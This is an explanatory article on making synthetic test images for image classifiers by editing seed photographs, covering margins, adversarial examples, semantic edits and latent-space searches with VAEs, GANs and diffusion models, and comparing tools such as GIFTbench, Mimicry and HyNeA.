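# Synthetic test images made by small changes to real photographs

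## What it means to push a photograph into another class

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one name from a fixed list. Developers usually measure its accuracy on photographs held back from training, which may not cover some situations that arise in use. Synthetic test images are one way to look for errors that those photographs don't reveal. A tester takes a real photograph that the classifier labels correctly, called the seed image, makes a change that a person would find plausible, and checks whether the label changes. Work on these images comes from software testing, computer security and research on explaining models, and terms vary between fields.

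Prabhu, Yenamandra and colleagues (2023), in *LANCE*, used an image generator to redraw a photograph of a black monkey on top of a tree, changing the leaves from green to orange. The classifier's output changed from "howler monkey", with 98% confidence, to "gorilla", with 75% confidence. Leaf colour has no bearing on whether an animal is a gorilla, so this looks like a mistake. The classifier seems to rely partly on green surroundings to recognise howler monkeys. Across a group of colour edits to howler monkey pictures, confidence in the right class changed by an average of 40 percentage points.

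A flip is a change in the predicted class between the seed and the altered image. Flips are fairly easy to produce, but judging the value of a given flip is harder and depends on some definitions.

### Scores, margin and decision boundary

The last layer of a typical classifier computes one number for each class, and a function called softmax converts these numbers into positive scores that add up to 1. The classifier predicts the class with the highest score. People often call that score the classifier's confidence, although it is only a rough estimate of the chance that the prediction is right. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) distorted images of handwritten digits so that one network misclassified 89.4% of them, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

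The margin compares the class that ought to win with its strongest rival. If s_k(x) is the score of class k on image x, and y is the expected class, then

margin(x) = s_y(x) − (the largest s_k(x) among all classes k other than y).

The margin is positive while the classifier is right and becomes negative when its answer changes to a wrong class. Two pairs of images from Prabhu and colleagues show how the margin behaves. Both use ResNet-50, a common classifier trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs with 1,000 classes in its standard version.

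| Image | Score of expected class | Highest other score | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Howler monkey on a branch, original leaves | 0.9935 | 0.0026 (siamang) | 0.991 |
| The same, orange leaves | 0.2299 | 0.7330 (spider monkey) | −0.503 |
| Woman wearing a seat belt in a car | 0.9606 | 0.0058 (car mirror) | 0.955 |
| The same, in a bus | 0.1959 | 0.0673 (hair spray) | 0.129 |

The orange leaves flip the predicted class, but the bus does not. With the bus added, "seat belt" still wins with a score below 20%, because the rest of the total is spread thinly over many classes. A count of right and wrong answers would show no effect from the bus, while the margin shows that most of the classifier's lead has gone. The margin is also useful for guiding a search program because it changes with almost every edit, whereas the predicted class stays the same until it flips and so doesn't show which earlier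 edits are promising. *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues, 2024) uses the margin in a program that keeps the altered images with the lowest margins, varies them further, and stops when a margin falls below zero.

The decision boundary is the set of images on which the top two classes tie. An image that changes gradually from one predicted class to another must cross it. In practice, testers also count near-ties as boundary images, as Weißl, Abdellatif and colleagues (2024) do in *Targeted Deep Learning System Boundary Testing*. A search can look for any boundary or for the boundary with a particular class. Weißl and colleagues choose the class with the second-highest score on the seed image. If 6 has the second-highest score on a picture of a 5, the boundary between 5 and 6 is probably the nearest one.

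### When a flip is an error

A classifier assigns image x the class f(x), and people assign it the class h(x). The tester starts with a seed image x for which f(x) = h(x) = y, and wants a new image x′ that is close to x and plausible as a picture. People should still assign x′ to class y, but the classifier should not, so h(x′) = y and f(x′) ≠ y.

The classifier must get the seed right to begin with because otherwise, as Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025) explain in *SCOOTER*, somebody could leave the image untouched and claim a success. They also require the seed to have exactly one correct label, since otherwise the classifier could move from one right answer to another. The second problem applies to a prominent example in *LANCE*. The seed shows huskies pulling a sled, with the label "dogsled", and ResNet-50 gives "dogsled" 53% and "Eskimo dog" 27%. When schnauzers replace the huskies,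 the top answer becomes "standard schnauzer", at 80%. The result shows that recognition of the sled depends on the breed of dog. But there are schnauzers in the picture and ImageNet has a class for them, so it seems harsh to call the new answer wrong.

"Close" has no agreed measure. Adding up pixel differences works badly here, because orange leaves change thousands of pixels but not the animal. Some methods limit the edit to one nameable change, and others measure distance inside the image generator. The hardest condition to guarantee is h(x′) = y, because nobody has labelled x′. Test generators usually give the new image the seed's label, assuming that a small change cannot have altered the label, as Riccio and Tonella (2022) describe in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*.

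That assumption sometimes fails, so a flip can have three different outcomes. Maryam and colleagues illustrate them with handwritten digits, and the same distinctions hold for photographs.

- **Valid and label-preserving.** The image still belongs to the classifier's task, and its correct class is still that of the seed. A misclassified 9 that any reader would call a 9 is of this kind.
- **Valid with a changed label.** The image is a clear member of the task, but of another class. An edit may have closed the top of a 4 and made it a 9.
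- **Invalid.** People no longer recognise the image as belonging to the task at all. The edit has left a scribble that is no digit.

A changed prediction is a genuine error only if the edited image is valid and the original label still applies to it. If the edit changes the correct label, the classifier's new answer may be right. Prabhu and colleagues found such a case in their own output, where an edit to a photograph labelled "space bar" turned the typewriter into a stapler, which has no space bar. A classifier is right to drop the old label there. Its new answer could still be wrong, but the tester cannot establish that without asking a person to label the edited image.

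An invalid image has no right answer to compare the classifier's output against. Riccio and Tonella define an input as valid if a human can confidently assign it a label from the task's own list. Ordinary software can often reject input outside its domain, as when a square-root function rejects a negative number. An image classifier accepts any grid of numbers of the right size, so a classifier of animals will label a photograph of a car as an animal. Validity is a weaker requirement than realism, since a crudely retouched dog may look unreal but still be recognisable as a dog.

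### Finding errors and explaining answers

Some researchers use the same kind of search to explain a classifier's answer rather than catch a mistake, and confusing the two purposes causes trouble. In *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models*, Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues (2026) ask "what minimal change to this image would flip the model's prediction?" The result is a counterfactual image, which differs from the original in some respect and otherwise stays the same.

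Pushing a photograph into another class can expose a classifier's error or explain its decision, and the mathematics is nearly the same for both. Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, notes that both come from minimising the distance from the original image x to the changed image x′, plus a weighted penalty for the gap between the classifier's output and the desired class. Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, call the two procedures formally equivalent and say they differ in the meaning of what changes. Freiesleben's distinction is sharper and more useful for judging a change of class. An image that exposes an error must be assigned a class that is wrong by human standards. An explanation doesn't need a wrong class, but it must stay as close to the original as possible, because each unnecessary change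 makes it harder to tell what mattered to the classification.

In one of Freiesleben's examples, removing the lower-left stroke of a 6 makes the classifier return 5. The picture has become a 5, so the flip shows that the classifier uses the relevant stroke. In another, a few stray dots around a 0 make the classifier return 5, which is an error because the picture is still a 0. Prabhu and colleagues make a similar distinction for a smile classifier. An explanation might alter the curve of the lips, while a test would alter the hair colour, which ought to be irrelevant.

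When the goal is explanation, then, the image's true class may change, and some recent work intends it to. In *CounterFlow*, Sevellec, Fromont and colleagues (2026) start from the plain formula, which selects the closest image that gets a different class. They observe that it produces adversarial examples, images that change the classifier's answer without looking like the new class. They therefore also require x′ to be reasonably probable among real images of the new class. A method that meets this condition well is good for explanation but poor for finding errors, because the classifier's new answer is right for the method's best outputs.

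If a classifier's decision boundary ran exactly where people would put it, every edit that crossed the boundary would also change the true class. A tester would find no errors, however many flips the search produced, and the explanations would be excellent. Errors occur where the classifier's boundary differs from the human one, and a raw count of flips does not measure that difference.

*Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation* (Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco, 2026) separates robustness tests, which preserve an image's meaning, from generalisation tests, which look for new valid images near or across a boundary. Boundary testing fits neither purpose neatly. Images near a boundary are often ambiguous to people as well, so a flip between 4 and 9 on a digit that readers would dispute is weak evidence of a fault. Pushing harder for flips can make this worse. According to *Generating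 Risky Samples with Conformity Constraints via Diffusion Models* (2025), earlier methods failed to keep the true label when they generated high-risk images, and the paper proposes an explicit constraint on the label.

### From pixel noise to semantic edits

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) reported the first well-known flips in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, and introduced the term "adversarial examples" for images misclassified after changes too faint to notice. Given an image x and a chosen wrong label, they looked for the smallest pattern r that would make the classifier give x + r that label while keeping every pixel within its legal range. They could not solve this exactly for a neural network, so they minimised a weighted sum of the size of r and the classifier's loss on the wrong label. Using imperceptible changes, they got AlexNet, a leading ImageNet classifier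 of the time, to label a random selection of photographs "ostrich".

Experiments on images of digits show that the direction of the change matters far more than its size. On a pixel scale from 0 to 1, tailored noise with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced a network's accuracy to zero. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable, but accuracy was still 51%.

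Goodfellow and colleagues explained how such small changes can have a large effect. If part of a network computes a weighted sum of its inputs, and each input shifts by a tiny amount ε, upward where its weight is positive and downward where it is negative, then every shift raises the sum. With n inputs and an average weight of size m, the sum grows by ε × m × n. For a colour image with 150,000 input values, an average weight of size 0.01 and a shift of 0.007, the sum grows by about 10. In their ImageNet demonstration, 0.007 corresponded to the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record. This reasoning led them to the fast gradient sign method, a one-step attack that computes how the loss changes with each pixel and moves every pixel by ε in the direction that raises the loss. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) reproduces their best-known picture, a panda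 that the network labels "gibbon" after the change. Theoretical work continues, for example in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026).

Pixel noise is convenient for testing because the picture looks the same, so its true label is almost never in doubt. However, Riccio and Tonella point out that such noise patterns rarely occur in the world unless a camera malfunctions, so they consider them better suited to security testing than to checking how a classifier will perform in ordinary use. A semantic edit is a change that a person can see and name, such as a different background, colour or pose. These features do vary in real photographs, which makes semantic edits more relevant to ordinary use, but the label of an edited picture needs checking.

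Hosseini and Poovendran (2018) named and defined this idea in *Semantic Adversarial Examples*. Under their definition, people still recognize the original object in the altered image, but the classifier does not. The pixels may change by any amount. Researchers had already used rotations, visible stickers and images from generative models to cause errors, but Hosseini and Poovendran excluded generated images from their definition because these might belong to a different class.

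Their own method expresses each pixel as hue (position on the colour wheel), saturation (colourfulness) and value (brightness), then shifts the hue of every pixel by one random amount and the saturation by another, leaving brightness alone. This preserves the object's outlines, which matters because psychology experiments indicate that people name objects by shape more than by colour. The program tries up to 1,000 shifts for each image, starting with small changes in saturation, and stops when the predicted class changes. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the accuracy of a network named VGG16 fell from 93.6% to 5.7%. A network trained to withstand pixel noise fell from 87.3% to 8.4%, so protection against invisible changes did not extend to visible ones. A network trained on recoloured images reached 69.1% accuracy under the same attack.

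The 5.7% is the share of test images that the classifier still got right after as many as 1,000 attempts to find a colour that would fool it. A single random hue shift fooled it on a little more than 14% of images, far fewer than the 94% fooled by repeated attempts. The smaller effect is closer to what an unusually coloured object might cause in practice.

The colour shift was also less effective in a later study. Fazlija and colleagues ran it on 2,966 ImageNet photographs against a ResNet-50 trained to resist pixel noise, and it succeeded on 14.2% of them. The images, the network and possibly the search settings differ from those of 2018, so this is not a direct replication, but it suggests that the near-total collapse on CIFAR-10 is a poor guide to other settings. They also asked 74 people to rate pictures from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real). Real photographs averaged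 0.92 and colour-shifted ones −1.06. *Natural Color Fool* (2022), which credits Hosseini and Poovendran with starting this line of work, recolours regions of a picture using a library of realistic colours. In the same study, its attack succeeded on 92.2% of the photographs, but the results were rated even lower, at −1.69. These ratings matter more to an attacker who wants to escape notice than to a tester, because a picture with orange leaves may look odd and still show a howler monkey.

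### Three kinds of image generator

A colour shift needs only arithmetic, but turning the leaves orange while leaving the monkey alone, or moving it to another forest, requires some model of what photographs look like. Byun, Vijayakumar and colleagues (2020) note in *Manifold-based Test Generation for Image Classifiers* that a grey image of only 28 × 28 pixels can take 256 to the power 784 forms, and one chosen at random has almost no chance of showing anything recognisable. Generative models use examples to learn which of the possible images are realistic. Many use a latent space, a compact numerical representation in which each point corresponds to an image.

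A variational autoencoder, or VAE, consists of two neural networks, an encoder and a decoder. The encoder turns an image into a probability distribution over short lists of numbers, called latent codes, and the decoder rebuilds the image from a code drawn from that distribution. Training rewards accurate rebuilding and also keeps these distributions close to a standard bell-shaped one, so that the latent space has few gaps and neighbouring points give similar pictures. Byun and colleagues plot handwritten digits in a two-dimensional latent space, where each digit forms a cluster and the clusters for 4 and 9 overlap. A point in the overlap may decode to something between the two digits. VAEs are convenient for testing because the encoder gives a latent code for any real image directly, but their pictures are often less realistic than those of the other two families.

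A generative adversarial network, or GAN, also has two networks, but they train against each other. The generator turns random latent vectors into images. The discriminator learns to tell real images from generated ones, and the generator learns to produce images that the discriminator mistakes for real ones. The results are often sharper than a VAE's, but training can be unstable, and the generator may settle on a narrow range of pictures, a failure called mode collapse. A basic GAN has no encoder, so editing a real photograph first requires finding a latent vector that reproduces it, a step called inversion. Some testers skip that step. Maryam and colleagues encoded real test images for their VAEs but started from random vectors for their GANs and diffusion models, so those seeds were synthetic.

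To train a diffusion model, a program adds random noise to an image over many small steps until little else remains, and a network learns to reverse the process. To make a new picture, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little at each step. Stable Diffusion, a widely used example, does this in a latent space and follows a written description of the desired image. To change a real photograph, an editor first finds the noise from which the model would regenerate it, a step called inversion, and then repeats the denoising with an altered instruction. Because the picture emerges gradually, the editor can steer it at many points, but generation is slower. Sevellec and colleagues describe diffusion as the dominant approach to high-quality image generation in 2026, though they use flow matching, a newer, related method in which the network learns a velocity for each point and carries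 an image along a fixed path from start to finish.

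## Searching a generative model's latent space

Nearby points in a latent space usually produce similar images, so a program can search the space by repeatedly altering a latent code. It decodes each altered code into an image, runs a classifier on the image and keeps the alterations that reduce the classifier's margin. Some searches start from a real photograph and others from random numbers, which affects what a tester can conclude when the classifier's label changes.

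### Attribute settings for faces

Some early methods varied only a few settings, each controlling a named attribute. *Semantic Adversarial Attacks* (Joshi, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2019) used the face generators Fader Networks and AttGAN, which encode a photograph and let the user separately adjust attributes such as glasses, age or skin tone. The program passes a photograph through the generator, measures the classifier's loss on the result, and computes how that loss depends on each setting. It then adjusts the settings to increase the loss, and repeats until the classifier's answer changes. This requires the classifier's internal gradients, which testers call white-box access.

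The target classifier labels faces male or female and was 99.7% accurate on test photographs from CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces. On 500 of those photographs, a gradient search over the glasses setting cut accuracy to 52%, over age to 35% and over nose shape to 14%. With one generator, searching over three attributes at once cut accuracy to between 1% and 3%. Joshi and colleagues also tried ten random settings per photograph and kept the one that was worst for the classifier. With these random settings, accuracy stayed between 89% and 96% for the same three single attributes. With five AttGAN attributes, random settings cut accuracy to 33% and the gradient search only to 70%, perhaps because the search got stuck.

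These figures are based on the assumption that the original label stays correct after any edit, which is doubtful for some attributes. For example, the AttGAN runs could add a moustache, which might well change a person's own answer about the face. Joshi and colleagues also note that attributes are hard to separate, and show pictures with severe artifacts that the classifier still labelled correctly.

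Qiu, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *SemanticAdv*, gave the search more room. Their generator, StarGAN, can process a face with its original attributes and again with, say, blonde hair. Each version passes through the generator as a feature map, a large block of numbers that the later layers turn into pixels. The program blends the two maps with a separate weight for every entry:

f* = β ⊙ f(original) + (1 − β) ⊙ f(edited)

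Here ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry, and each weight in β lies between 0 and 1. The program searches for weights that fool the target and penalises weights that differ sharply between neighbouring positions.

The attacks targeted face verification, which decides whether two photographs show the same person, and tried to make each person pass for a chosen stranger. Qiu and colleagues tried 17 attribute edits on each of 1,280 people and counted a success if any edit worked. Against one verification network at its looser threshold, blending feature maps succeeded for everyone, while blending the attribute value itself, a single number, succeeded for 0.08%. The success therefore came almost entirely from the extra weights in the feature-map blend rather than from changing an attribute such as hair colour. Those weights can also carry patterns that nobody could name, so the blend is only loosely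 a semantic edit. When 77 people compared images, they picked the SemanticAdv images as reasonable-looking in 39% of trials, where 50% would be chance, and images with pixel noise in 30%.

Both methods need a generator trained on attribute labels, which few image collections have. Later testers moved to generators that need at most a class label or a short written description, and searched the latent code as a whole. For changes that can be named, testers now mostly use editors that follow written instructions.

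### Searching the whole code

*SINVAD* (Kang, Feldt and Yoo, 2020) applied this idea with a VAE to MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits, and SVHN, a set of house numbers cropped from Google Street View. The MNIST codes had 400 numbers, about half the image's 784 pixels, which made the search space smaller. The larger benefit is that most codes decode to something like a digit, whereas most combinations of pixels don't resemble anything.

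Kang and colleagues ran the same search on pixels and on latent codes, starting from random points. The program changed one number at a time and kept the change if it brought the image closer to a chosen level of "surprise", a measure of how unusual the classifier's internal activity is compared with its activity on training images. The two searches reached similar scores, but the pixel search produced an image like television static, while the latent search produced one like a digit. Kang and colleagues judged the results by eye. They used only small pictures of digits, so the experiment did not show how well the approach would work on photographs of objects.

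### A genetic search step by step

Maryam and colleagues built one search program that works with a VAE, a GAN or a diffusion model, so they can compare the three fairly. The program is a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of candidates, discards the worse ones and recombines the rest. It needs only the classifier's output scores.

1. **Start.** With a VAE, the program encodes a real test image. With a GAN or a diffusion model, it draws a random code and requests the class through a label or a written prompt. If the classifier gets the resulting image wrong, the program abandons that seed.
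2. **Mutate.** The program makes 25 variants of the seed's code z with the formula z′ = z + εδ. Here ε is a list of random numbers from a standard normal distribution, one for each number in z, and δ is the step size.
3. **Score.** The generator turns the 25 codes into images, and the program computes each image's margin. If the lowest margin is below zero, the program returns that image and stops.
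4. **Adjust the step.** If the lowest margin is the same as in the previous round, δ doubles. Otherwise δ goes back to its initial value.
5. **Select and cross over.** The 10 codes with the lowest margins survive. To fill the other 15 places, the program repeatedly picks two survivors, cuts both codes at the same random point, joins the first part of one to the second part of the other, and mutates the result.
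6. **Clamp.** Any number outside the range observed during the generator's training moves back to the nearest limit. The program then returns to step 3, for at most 250 rounds.

The search always keeps the best code, so the lowest margin stays the same only when no new code has a lower one. Each time this happens, δ doubles, so after ten such rounds in a row it is 1,024 times its initial value. A search that begins with tiny steps can therefore still end far from its seed.

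This two-round example uses invented values, with codes of four numbers, a population of four and two survivors. The seed is a handwritten 4 with the code (0.50, −1.20, 0.30, 0.80) and a margin of 0.90. The initial δ is 0.1, and codes in training ranged from −1.5 to 1.5. If ε is (1.0, −0.5, 2.0, 0.0), the mutation formula gives variant B the code (0.60, −1.25, 0.50, 0.80). Variant D, from another random draw, has the code (0.45, −1.10, 0.35, 0.95).

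| Round | Margins | Lowest margin | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A 0.88, B 0.71, C 0.93, D 0.80 | 0.71, down from 0.90 | B and D survive; δ stays at 0.1 |
| 2 | B 0.71, D 0.80, E 0.74, F 0.77 | 0.71, unchanged | B and E survive; δ doubles to 0.2 |

Codes E and F are children of B and D. E takes its first two numbers from B and its last two from D, which gives (0.60, −1.25, 0.35, 0.95), and mutation changes it to (0.65, −1.35, 0.50, 0.90). Neither child beats B in round 2, so δ doubles. The program then joins the first half of E to the second half of B and mutates the result with the larger step, which gives (1.05, −1.55, 0.60, 1.10). The second number is below the training range, so clamping raises it to −1.50. If the image from this code has a margin of −0.06, the search ends with a flip. The procedure does not check whether the picture still shows a 4.

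### From flips to genuine errors

People did that checking in the study. Maryam and colleagues ran the search on five tasks: MNIST, SVHN, CIFAR-10's ten classes of small photographs, and the teddy bear and pizza classes of ImageNet. For each task they trained or adapted one generator of each family and gave it 100 starting codes. They set the initial δ to one ten-thousandth or one thousandth of the range of the generator's codes.

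They then recruited 364 people through a crowdsourcing site. Two people looked at each flipped image and chose the class it showed or marked it as outside the task. For the ImageNet images, the choices were the expected class, the eight classes the classifier predicted most often, another real-world object, or no real-world object. An image counted as valid only if both people found a class for it, so disagreements lower the counts of valid images.

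The next table gives the results for the larger step. Usable seeds are those, out of 100, that the classifier got right. The last column divides the number of label-preserving images by the total number of flips to give the share of flips that are genuine errors.

| Task | Generator | Usable seeds | Flips | Valid | Label-preserving | Genuine errors per flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | VAE | 99 | 99 | 73 | 36 | 36% |
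| | GAN | 99 | 96 | 67 | 42 | 44% |
| | Diffusion | 87 | 87 | 35 | 12 | 14% |
| SVHN | VAE | 66 | 66 | 26 | 8 | 12% |
| | GAN | 84 | 83 | 30 | 15 | 18% |
| | Diffusion | 95 | 95 | 22 | 4 | 4% |
| CIFAR-10 | VAE | 39 | 39 | 12 | 4 | 10% |
| | GAN | 69 | 69 | 22 | 5 | 7% |
| | Diffusion | 87 | 87 | 54 | 37 | 43% |
| Teddy bear | VAE | 14 | 14 | 14 | 9 | 64% |
| | GAN | 85 | 85 | 71 | 23 | 27% |
| | Diffusion | 87 | 87 | 82 | 46 | 53% |
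| Pizza | VAE | 25 | 25 | 20 | 15 | 60% |
| | GAN | 99 | 99 | 86 | 44 | 44% |
| | Diffusion | 73 | 73 | 73 | 63 | 86% |

Almost every search ended in a flip, so the number of flips is a poor measure of a generator's quality. The diffusion model produced 87 flips on teddy bears and 87 on MNIST. People found 82 of the teddy bear images valid, and 46 of those still showed a teddy bear. On MNIST, only 35 were valid, and 12 still showed the right digit. Across all tasks and generators, 363 of the 1,104 flips were genuine errors, about a third.

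The best generator depends on the type of image. The GAN found the most genuine errors on both sets of digits, and the diffusion model found the most on the three tasks with photographs of objects. Maryam and colleagues suggest that small, plain digits have too little detail for diffusion to help, and that a model first trained on colour images had trouble adapting to grey ones. On teddy bears, the classifier recognised almost the same number of starting images from the GAN and the diffusion model, but the diffusion model found twice as many genuine errors. The VAE had the highest share of recognised starting images that led to genuine errors, at 64%, but it found only nine errors because the classifier recognised just 14 of its 100 starting images.

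The difference between validity and label preservation is clearest on ImageNet. ImageNet covers so many objects that a picture of a teddy bear can change until the bear is gone and still show something people recognise. Large changes to a digit more often produce a scribble.

Maryam and colleagues found no clear evidence that a larger initial step generally harms validity or label preservation. That seems right for most of the tasks, but their counts for the diffusion model on SVHN are an exception. With the smaller step, 15 of its 66 flips were genuine errors, compared with 4 of 95 with the larger step. The smaller step had a drawback on MNIST, where the VAE flipped only 4 of its 99 seeds within 250 rounds.

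Diffusion is also slow. The diffusion model took about 1.9 seconds to generate one ImageNet-sized picture, the GAN 0.02 seconds and the VAE 0.01 seconds. A typical teddy bear search at the larger step lasted about 7 rounds with diffusion and 26 with the GAN. At 25 images a round, generated one at a time, that comes to five or six minutes with diffusion and about 14 seconds with the GAN. Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues have since released the framework, with pretrained generators and a graphical interface, in *GIFTbench* (2026), and other researchers now use that name for the method.

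### Mixing in the runner-up class

Mimicry, a boundary-testing tool by Weißl and colleagues, moves an image towards the class that the classifier ranks second, whereas random mutation has no preferred direction. It uses StyleGAN, a GAN with an extra network that converts the random input into an intermediate code w, which has a separate part for each layer of the generator. In StyleGAN2, the first three layers mainly control shape and viewpoint, the next four control texture and finer structure, and the last ones control colour.

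Mimicry samples a code w₀ for the original class and a code w_g for the runner-up, then combines them:

w′ = κw₀ + (1 − κ)w_g

Each layer has its own weight κ, so a mixture can keep a car's shape while taking most of its colour from a truck. A genetic algorithm searches for good weights. Its main goal is a tie between the top two classes' scores, which it measures as their difference divided by their sum. Invented scores of 0.90 and 0.05 give 0.89, while 0.48 and 0.46 give 0.02. A further goal favours sets of weights unlike those already tried. The target can also change during the search if a different class becomes the runner-up.

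Weißl and colleagues compared Mimicry with SINVAD, allowing 15,000 classifier predictions for each image. They measured how often a search moved away from its boundary, so that the original class was no longer among the classifier's top two. On CIFAR-10 this happened in none of Mimicry's results and 30% of SINVAD's. On ten ImageNet classes it happened in 7% of Mimicry's results and 59% of SINVAD's.

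People's judgements were less favourable. About 20 raters for each set of images marked every class they could recognise. For CIFAR-10 they recognised the original class in 47% of Mimicry's images and 26% of SINVAD's, but for ImageNet the figures were 19% and 24%. They saw the runner-up class in another 6% of Mimicry's ImageNet images, so in about three-quarters of judgements they saw neither of the classes the image was supposed to lie between. Weißl and colleagues explain that SINVAD mostly blurs a picture, which often leaves the object recognisable at ImageNet's higher resolution, whereas Mimicry blends two objects into something unfamiliar. Mimicry therefore finds the classifier's boundary, but for complex photographs people often can't recognise the images it produces there.

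### Pulling codes towards the average

One remedy is to keep the codes closer to typical ones. Merabishvili and colleagues studied truncation, a standard StyleGAN setting that moves a code w towards w̄, the average code:

w′ = w̄ + ψ(w − w̄)

If ψ is 1, the code doesn't change. If ψ is 0.6, each number in the code keeps 60% of its distance from the average, so if the average is 0.2, a value of 1.2 becomes 0.8. Unlike clamping, which changes only extreme values, truncation shrinks every difference from the average. This usually makes the pictures more realistic and more alike.

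Merabishvili and colleagues mixed styles as Mimicry does, but looked for the smallest amount of the rival class that would cause a flip. For each value of ψ, they collected 25 flipped images from each of three datasets. Two annotators saw each image with its original class and decided whether it was a valid example of that class. A yes therefore means the image is both valid and label-preserving, which is stricter than validity alone. The annotators may also have said yes more often because they were shown the class name instead of having to name the class themselves.

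| Dataset | ψ | Images accepted, of 25 | Average difference between accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.0 | 11 | 0.194 |
| | 0.6 | 20 | 0.152 |
| | 0.5 | 17 | 0.143 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.0 | 13 | 0.424 |
| | 0.6 | 17 | 0.383 |
| | 0.5 | 16 | 0.338 |

The last column uses LPIPS, which uses a neural network to measure how different two images look. A higher value means more variety. Moderate truncation produced more acceptable images but somewhat less variety, and stronger truncation reduced variety further without improving acceptance. This pattern is rough. On MNIST, variety was higher at ψ = 0.9 than without truncation, and with 25 images per setting, a few different judgements would change the ranking. On Fashion MNIST, a set of small clothing pictures, annotators accepted at least 23 of 25 images at every fixed setting, which left little room for truncation to improve acceptance.

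An adaptive version lowers ψ separately for each seed until the image passes automatic checks. On MNIST it produced 15 acceptable flips from 161 seeds, while a fixed ψ of 0.6 produced 20 from 455. The adaptive version's rate per seed was about twice as high, and its images were more varied. On CIFAR-10 it did no better than leaving truncation off.

Merabishvili and colleagues also tried lowering ψ without style mixing, stopping at the first flip. On Fashion MNIST, 93 seeds gave 25 flips, and the annotators accepted them all. In these cases, the image becomes more typical as the classifier's answer changes. In one MNIST example, people rejected the starting image although the classifier gave the expected answer. At ψ = 0.55, they accepted the image, but the classifier misclassified it.

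### Tuning a generator for one image

Genetic searches can need thousands of predictions because they are guided only by which candidates scored well. *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (Weissl, Riccio and colleagues, 2026) introduces HyNeA, which uses gradients instead. Weissl also led the work on Mimicry.

HyNeA first generates a picture of the requested class from random noise and checks that the classifier recognises it. It leaves the original diffusion model unchanged and attaches a trainable copy of some of its parts, called a HyperNet. The connections between the two start with weights of zero, so at first the HyperNet has no effect on the picture. HyNeA then generates the picture again and computes this loss on the result:

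L = ‖x′ − x‖ + cross-entropy(classifier's output on x′, target class)

The first term is the Frobenius distance, the square root of the sum of squared pixel differences between the original picture x and the new one x′. It discourages large changes. The cross-entropy term is small when the classifier gives the target class a high score. HyNeA works backwards through the classifier and all the denoising steps to find how each HyperNet weight affects the loss. It then adjusts the weights slightly and repeats the process until the prediction changes. It tunes the HyperNet separately for every test image, so it needs no examples of earlier failures. However, it requires white-box access to the classifier and a lot of memory.

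HyNeA's loss closely resembles the old formula for adversarial noise, a distance plus a penalty for missing the desired class. The older attacks changed pixels, but HyNeA changes a generator's weights, which should keep the result closer to a natural picture. However, a distance measured in pixels still counts a harmless new background as a large change.

Weissl and colleagues compared HyNeA with Mimicry and the diffusion version of GIFTbench on ten ImageNet classes and three classifiers, though GIFTbench covered only teddy bears and pizza. Each range in the table spans the results for the three classifiers.

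| | HyNeA | Mimicry | GIFTbench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images that flipped | 100% | 82–95% | 100% |
| Final answer outside the original top two classes | 0% | 12–52% | 75–84% |
| Average classifier evaluations per image | 17–25 | 2,485–2,529 | 282–700 |
| Average time per image, in seconds | 64–98 | 109–121 | 190–213 |

HyNeA needed about 1% as many evaluations as Mimicry, but it saved much less time because working backwards through a diffusion model is slow. The middle rows also favour HyNeA by design. GIFTbench accepts any wrong class, so an answer outside the top two is not a failure by its own standard. Mimicry ran with HyNeA's loss instead of its own goals, and with a budget of 2,700 evaluations rather than the 15,000 in its original study.

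The advantage was clearer for face attributes, where a classifier decides separately whether a face has each attribute, such as glasses or a smile. HyNeA changed the classifier's answer for the chosen attribute every time, GIFTbench in 47% of cases and Mimicry in 1%. Mimicry needs a generator that can produce the target class on request, and the face generator could not do this. HyNeA gets its direction from the classifier, so unlike the older face methods, it can alter an attribute that the generator has no label for.

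Weissl and colleagues also asked people whether the ImageNet pictures still showed the original class and how realistic they looked, with ratings converted to a scale from 0 to 1.

| | HyNeA | Mimicry | GIFTbench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label preservation | 0.787 | 0.287 | 0.463 |
| Realism | 0.750 | 0.388 | 0.438 |

The gap between HyNeA and Mimicry is large enough to take seriously, although only 20 people gave usable answers and their agreement was modest (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.336, where 1 is perfect agreement). The figure for GIFTbench is much weaker evidence because it comes from four pictures, one per class in each of the survey's two batches. In the larger study by Maryam and colleagues, the diffusion search at the larger step kept the label in 109 of 160 flips (68%) on the same two classes. The questions and settings differed, but HyNeA's lead over GIFTbench may be smaller than it appears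 in the survey.

High ratings also cannot show that HyNeA made a semantic edit, because a picture with invisible adversarial noise would score well on both questions. HyNeA's pictures do differ visibly from their originals, with an average structural similarity of about 0.76 where 1 means identical, but the loss doesn't require a change that a person could name. Very low learning rates took up to 20 minutes per image with little gain in quality, and high rates visibly damaged the pictures.

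### Real photographs and generated seeds

HyNeA, Mimicry, the truncation study and the benchmark's GAN and diffusion searches all start from generated images. The face methods, SINVAD's tests on existing images and the benchmark's VAE searches start from real photographs or scans.

When a search starts from a photograph, the generator must first rebuild it, and this alone can make the classifier fail. Rebuilding seems to do little harm to faces. In most of Joshi and colleagues' experiments with Fader Networks, the classifier still labelled over 80% of faces correctly after both rebuilding and random attribute changes. Qiu and colleagues added a correction that adjusts the generator's input until its output matches the photograph. For ImageNet the harm was severe. After the VAE had rebuilt 100 photographs, the classifier recognised 14 of the teddy bears and 25 of the pizzas, though its accuracy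 on ImageNet as a whole was 75%. A search can use only the photographs that the classifier still recognises, and these may not be typical of the originals. The blur from rebuilding may also have left some of them already close to a decision boundary, which would help explain why the teddy bear searches averaged fewer than two rounds at the larger step.

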